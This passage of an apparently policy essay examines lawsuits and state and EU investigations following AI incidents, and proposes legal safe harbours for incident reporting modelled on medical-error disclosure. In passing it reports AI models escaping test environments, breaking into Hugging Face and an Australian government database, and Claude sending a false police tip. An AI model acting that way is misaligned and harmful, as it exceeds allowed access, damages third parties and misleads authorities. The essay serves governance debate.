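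Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that ChatGPT users and families filed seven more suits in California that November, less than two weeks after OpenAI published its estimates of distress among users. The estimates probably didn't prompt the suits, since lawyers rarely prepare seven cases that quickly. The alleged harm came before the estimates and would have given the families reason to sue without them.

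Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing a claim from OpenAI's web page for parents. The state relies heavily on advertisements that presented ChatGPT as reliable and safe, along with news reports and academic studies. It alleges that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, and that the public could not avoid its dangers because OpenAI made no effort to publicise them.

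Florida's argument relies on OpenAI's reassurances and alleged silence at least as much as on its admissions. The argument is still an allegation, and OpenAI can reply that it has published a good deal about ChatGPT's faults. But if it succeeds, it would give companies a reason to warn people more clearly.

The complaint also shows that discovery can reach private writing. It quotes diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that had been disclosed in Elon Musk's case against the company, where Brockman had to read some of them to the jury. A company can therefore hardly count on an internal study staying secret.

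In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits cite documented cyberattacks and the companies' own statements that AI could someday destroy humanity.

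The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the breach of Hugging Face and stresses that OpenAI took days to discover it. The next examples include the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure supplied this evidence, which the nonprofits probably could not have used otherwise because the tip had landed in the spam folder. But other examples, such as an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government database, attracted wide news coverage, and the suit would very likely have gone ahead without the police tip.

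### Investigations after disclosure

US state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI before the 2026 break-ins came to light. In June, a coalition of them demanded documents on subjects including users' health data, children and sycophancy (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts their number at 42. OpenAI had published its account of GPT-4o's sycophancy more than a year earlier.

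The states moved much faster after the Hugging Face breach. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI announced its role, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent the company a letter telling it to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including internal reviews, drafts and other material behind its public statements, and any employee's concerns about testing. They warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it failed to preserve this evidence. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter as formal legal notice.

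The attorneys general took some of the categories in their request from OpenAI's post about the breach. For example, they quoted the passage on exposed credentials that OpenAI had added about a week earlier, and asked for everything related to it. They also used Hugging Face's technical account and reporting by Reuters.

Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defined the incident to include everything in OpenAI's post as it stood on 6 August, so later edits to the post would not narrow the demand. OpenAI had to supply earlier versions of each document as well as the current one. If an executive had softened a researcher's draft before publication, investigators could compare the two. OpenAI could still withhold documents by claiming privilege, but it had to list each one with its author,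 its recipients and the reason for withholding it.

Alabama also told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. This could reveal whether managers ignored warnings. It could also make staff hesitate to put concerns in writing, since their names might end up in a government file. The 15 states had asked OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but staff could still worry about being drawn into a case.

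California's attorney general was also reportedly investigating the breach, according to The Next Web. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' break-ins. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a report that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

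The legal basis for a European case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. One possible answer, suggested by Stanciuc's account, is that the companies may have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

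### Disclosure or conduct?

Officials say they are acting on what the companies did, and none of those cited here objected that OpenAI had disclosed too much. In their letter, the 15 attorneys general criticise OpenAI for failing to check that its test environment was isolated and for not noticing the escape. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) also cited a lack of oversight and safeguards when announcing the subpoena. Iowa's Brenna Bird complained of a lack of transparency (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday said companies should be open "when something goes wrong" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

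A company deciding whether to publish will care less about why officials investigated than about whether they would have done so even if nothing had been published. The table gives a rough judgement on this for each case.

| Investigation | Would officials probably have learned of the problem without the company's disclosure? |
|---|---|
| 42 states on OpenAI's effects on users | Yes, from users, families and the press |
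| 15 states, Alabama and California on the Hugging Face breach | Yes, because Hugging Face had announced it, though they might have taken longer to connect it to OpenAI |
| European Commission on OpenAI | Yes, for the same reason |
| European Commission on Anthropic | Probably not, because Anthropic found the break-ins in its own records |

Anthropic's case is therefore the best test of whether regulators punish companies for being honest. If the Commission treats Anthropic exactly like OpenAI, other developers may decide that searching old test records is a mistake. But the organisations whose systems Claude entered would have good reason to object if Anthropic paid nothing simply because it reported itself. A smaller penalty for companies that find and report their own violations would be a sensible compromise.

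The AI Act makes this compromise explicit for some companies but not for these two. When national authorities set fines for most violations, they must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. The separate article on fines for developers of general-purpose models does not list self-reporting as a factor, although it requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission could say publicly that it will count self-reporting in a company's favour.

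So far, the investigations have not stopped disclosure. OpenAI published its reporting framework and six incident reports in September, after Alabama's subpoena, and Anthropic published more incidents in October. But both companies were already under heavy scrutiny by then, so they may have had little to gain from withholding the reports.

The German wiki case is more worrying because OpenAI's leaders reportedly kept quiet about it while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face, which included legal demands. Fear of more legal demands could plausibly have played a part, but no public evidence shows that it did, and OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

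### Protecting reports from lawsuits

Governments could encourage candour by limiting how courts use safety reports. The US has done this in medicine since 2005, when the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act let hospitals send analyses of errors to independent patient safety organisations. People suing a hospital generally cannot obtain these analyses. Patients can still get their medical records and question the staff, because the Act does not protect the facts of what happened.

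A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why its chatbot encouraged a user's delusions, but not the conversation, the test results or the date the company noticed the problem. The hypothetical study of teenagers is a harder case because it would be both a safety analysis and the main evidence that harm occurred. If the law protected it, the parents might never find out that the company knew about the harm.

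Hospitals seem to value the medical system. In a 2019 report by the US health department's inspector general, 80% of hospitals that worked with a patient safety organisation said its feedback had helped prevent future problems. That figure reflects the opinion of hospitals, which benefit from the legal protection, and does not show that fewer patients were hurt.

Another option is to make a report public but bar its use in court. For example, anyone can read the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, but US law doesn't allow their use in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI incident reports would fit public disclosure better than a privilege. A plaintiff could learn from the report what to look for, but would have to prove the case with other evidence.

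Some proposals for AI go further and limit liability itself. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish and update documents describing how their models work and where they fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill would do little to encourage disclosure of harm to a teenager who uses a chatbot at home, because it covers only professional use.

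Protection is easiest to justify for people who report near misses. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses, since no harm resulted. They also note that fear of being identified and punished keeps people from reporting, even in anonymous systems. A promise of legal protection may not be enough if employees think their managers will work out who reported a problem.

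### Admitting mistakes at the University of Michigan

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate patients' injuries, tell patients what they had found, and apologise and offer compensation if the care had been poor. If the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended themselves in court.

In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. The monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits fell from 7.03 to 4.52 for new claims (36%) and from 2.13 to 0.75 for lawsuits (65%). Average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%, and the typical claim took less time to resolve.

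Michigan's results surprised many people and did not bear out a prediction made three years earlier. In *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) had judged it very unlikely that disclosure would reduce the number or cost of claims. Most injured patients never sue, partly because they don't know that an error caused their injury, so telling them could create many new claims.

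But the Michigan study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state towards the end of the period. The hospitals may also have become safer, so the drop in claims can't all be credited to honesty. It does show that a large hospital system could admit its errors without a surge in lawsuits.

Later studies give more modest support. Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that claims and legal costs fell after a hospital in Chicago introduced a similar programme. In Massachusetts, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared participating hospitals with similar ones outside the programme. The trend in new claims improved at some participating hospitals, but total compensation costs and the time taken to resolve claims did not clearly change. None of the participating hospitals had worse liability trends as a result, which may be the most reassuring finding for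 a company that fears a wave of lawsuits.

An apology without the rest of the programme seems to achieve little. Many US states have made doctors' apologies inadmissible in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits overall, and made them more likely for doctors who do not perform surgery. This may be because an apology alerts patients to an error but does not compensate them for it.

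The results from Michigan's hospitals are hard to apply to AI developers. The hospitals told individual patients about their own care, whereas a published study tells millions of people about a risk that may have affected them. Patients also usually know when an operation went badly, but someone whose marriage broke down after months of advice from a chatbot might not think to blame the chatbot until the developer publishes its findings. Studdert and colleagues' warning about new claims could therefore be right for AI even though it was wrong for Michigan.

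The closest match is an incident with a few identifiable victims. When an agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into another company's systems, the developer can explain what happened, apologise and pay for the damage. It can publish an account once the victims know.

### When protection shelters negligence

Legal protection for safety reports could also protect companies that ignore them. If Meta could have placed all its research on teenagers under a safety privilege, the Los Angeles jury might never have seen the survey about parental supervision. The public learned much of what it knows about that research through discovery and leaks rather than voluntary reports.

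The threat of legal action can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Attorneys general can investigate and sue, so companies that report to them still risk legal action. Removing that threat might lead companies to report more harms, but it might also increase the harm they cause.

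In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a hospital's argument that the federal patient safety law shielded reports on medical errors that the state already required it to keep. An AI law would need the same limit, so that a company could not keep a compulsory incident report secret by sending a copy to a protected body.

A reasonable safe harbour would prevent a company's prompt and honest analysis of an incident from being used to prove liability. Victims could still sue, and the logs, test results and dates would remain open to discovery. The company would lose the protection if it hid the harm from the people affected, or if a senior manager read the analysis and left a serious danger in place. Under these terms, the chatbot company could safely investigate why its heaviest teenage users had become isolated, as long as it acted on what it found.
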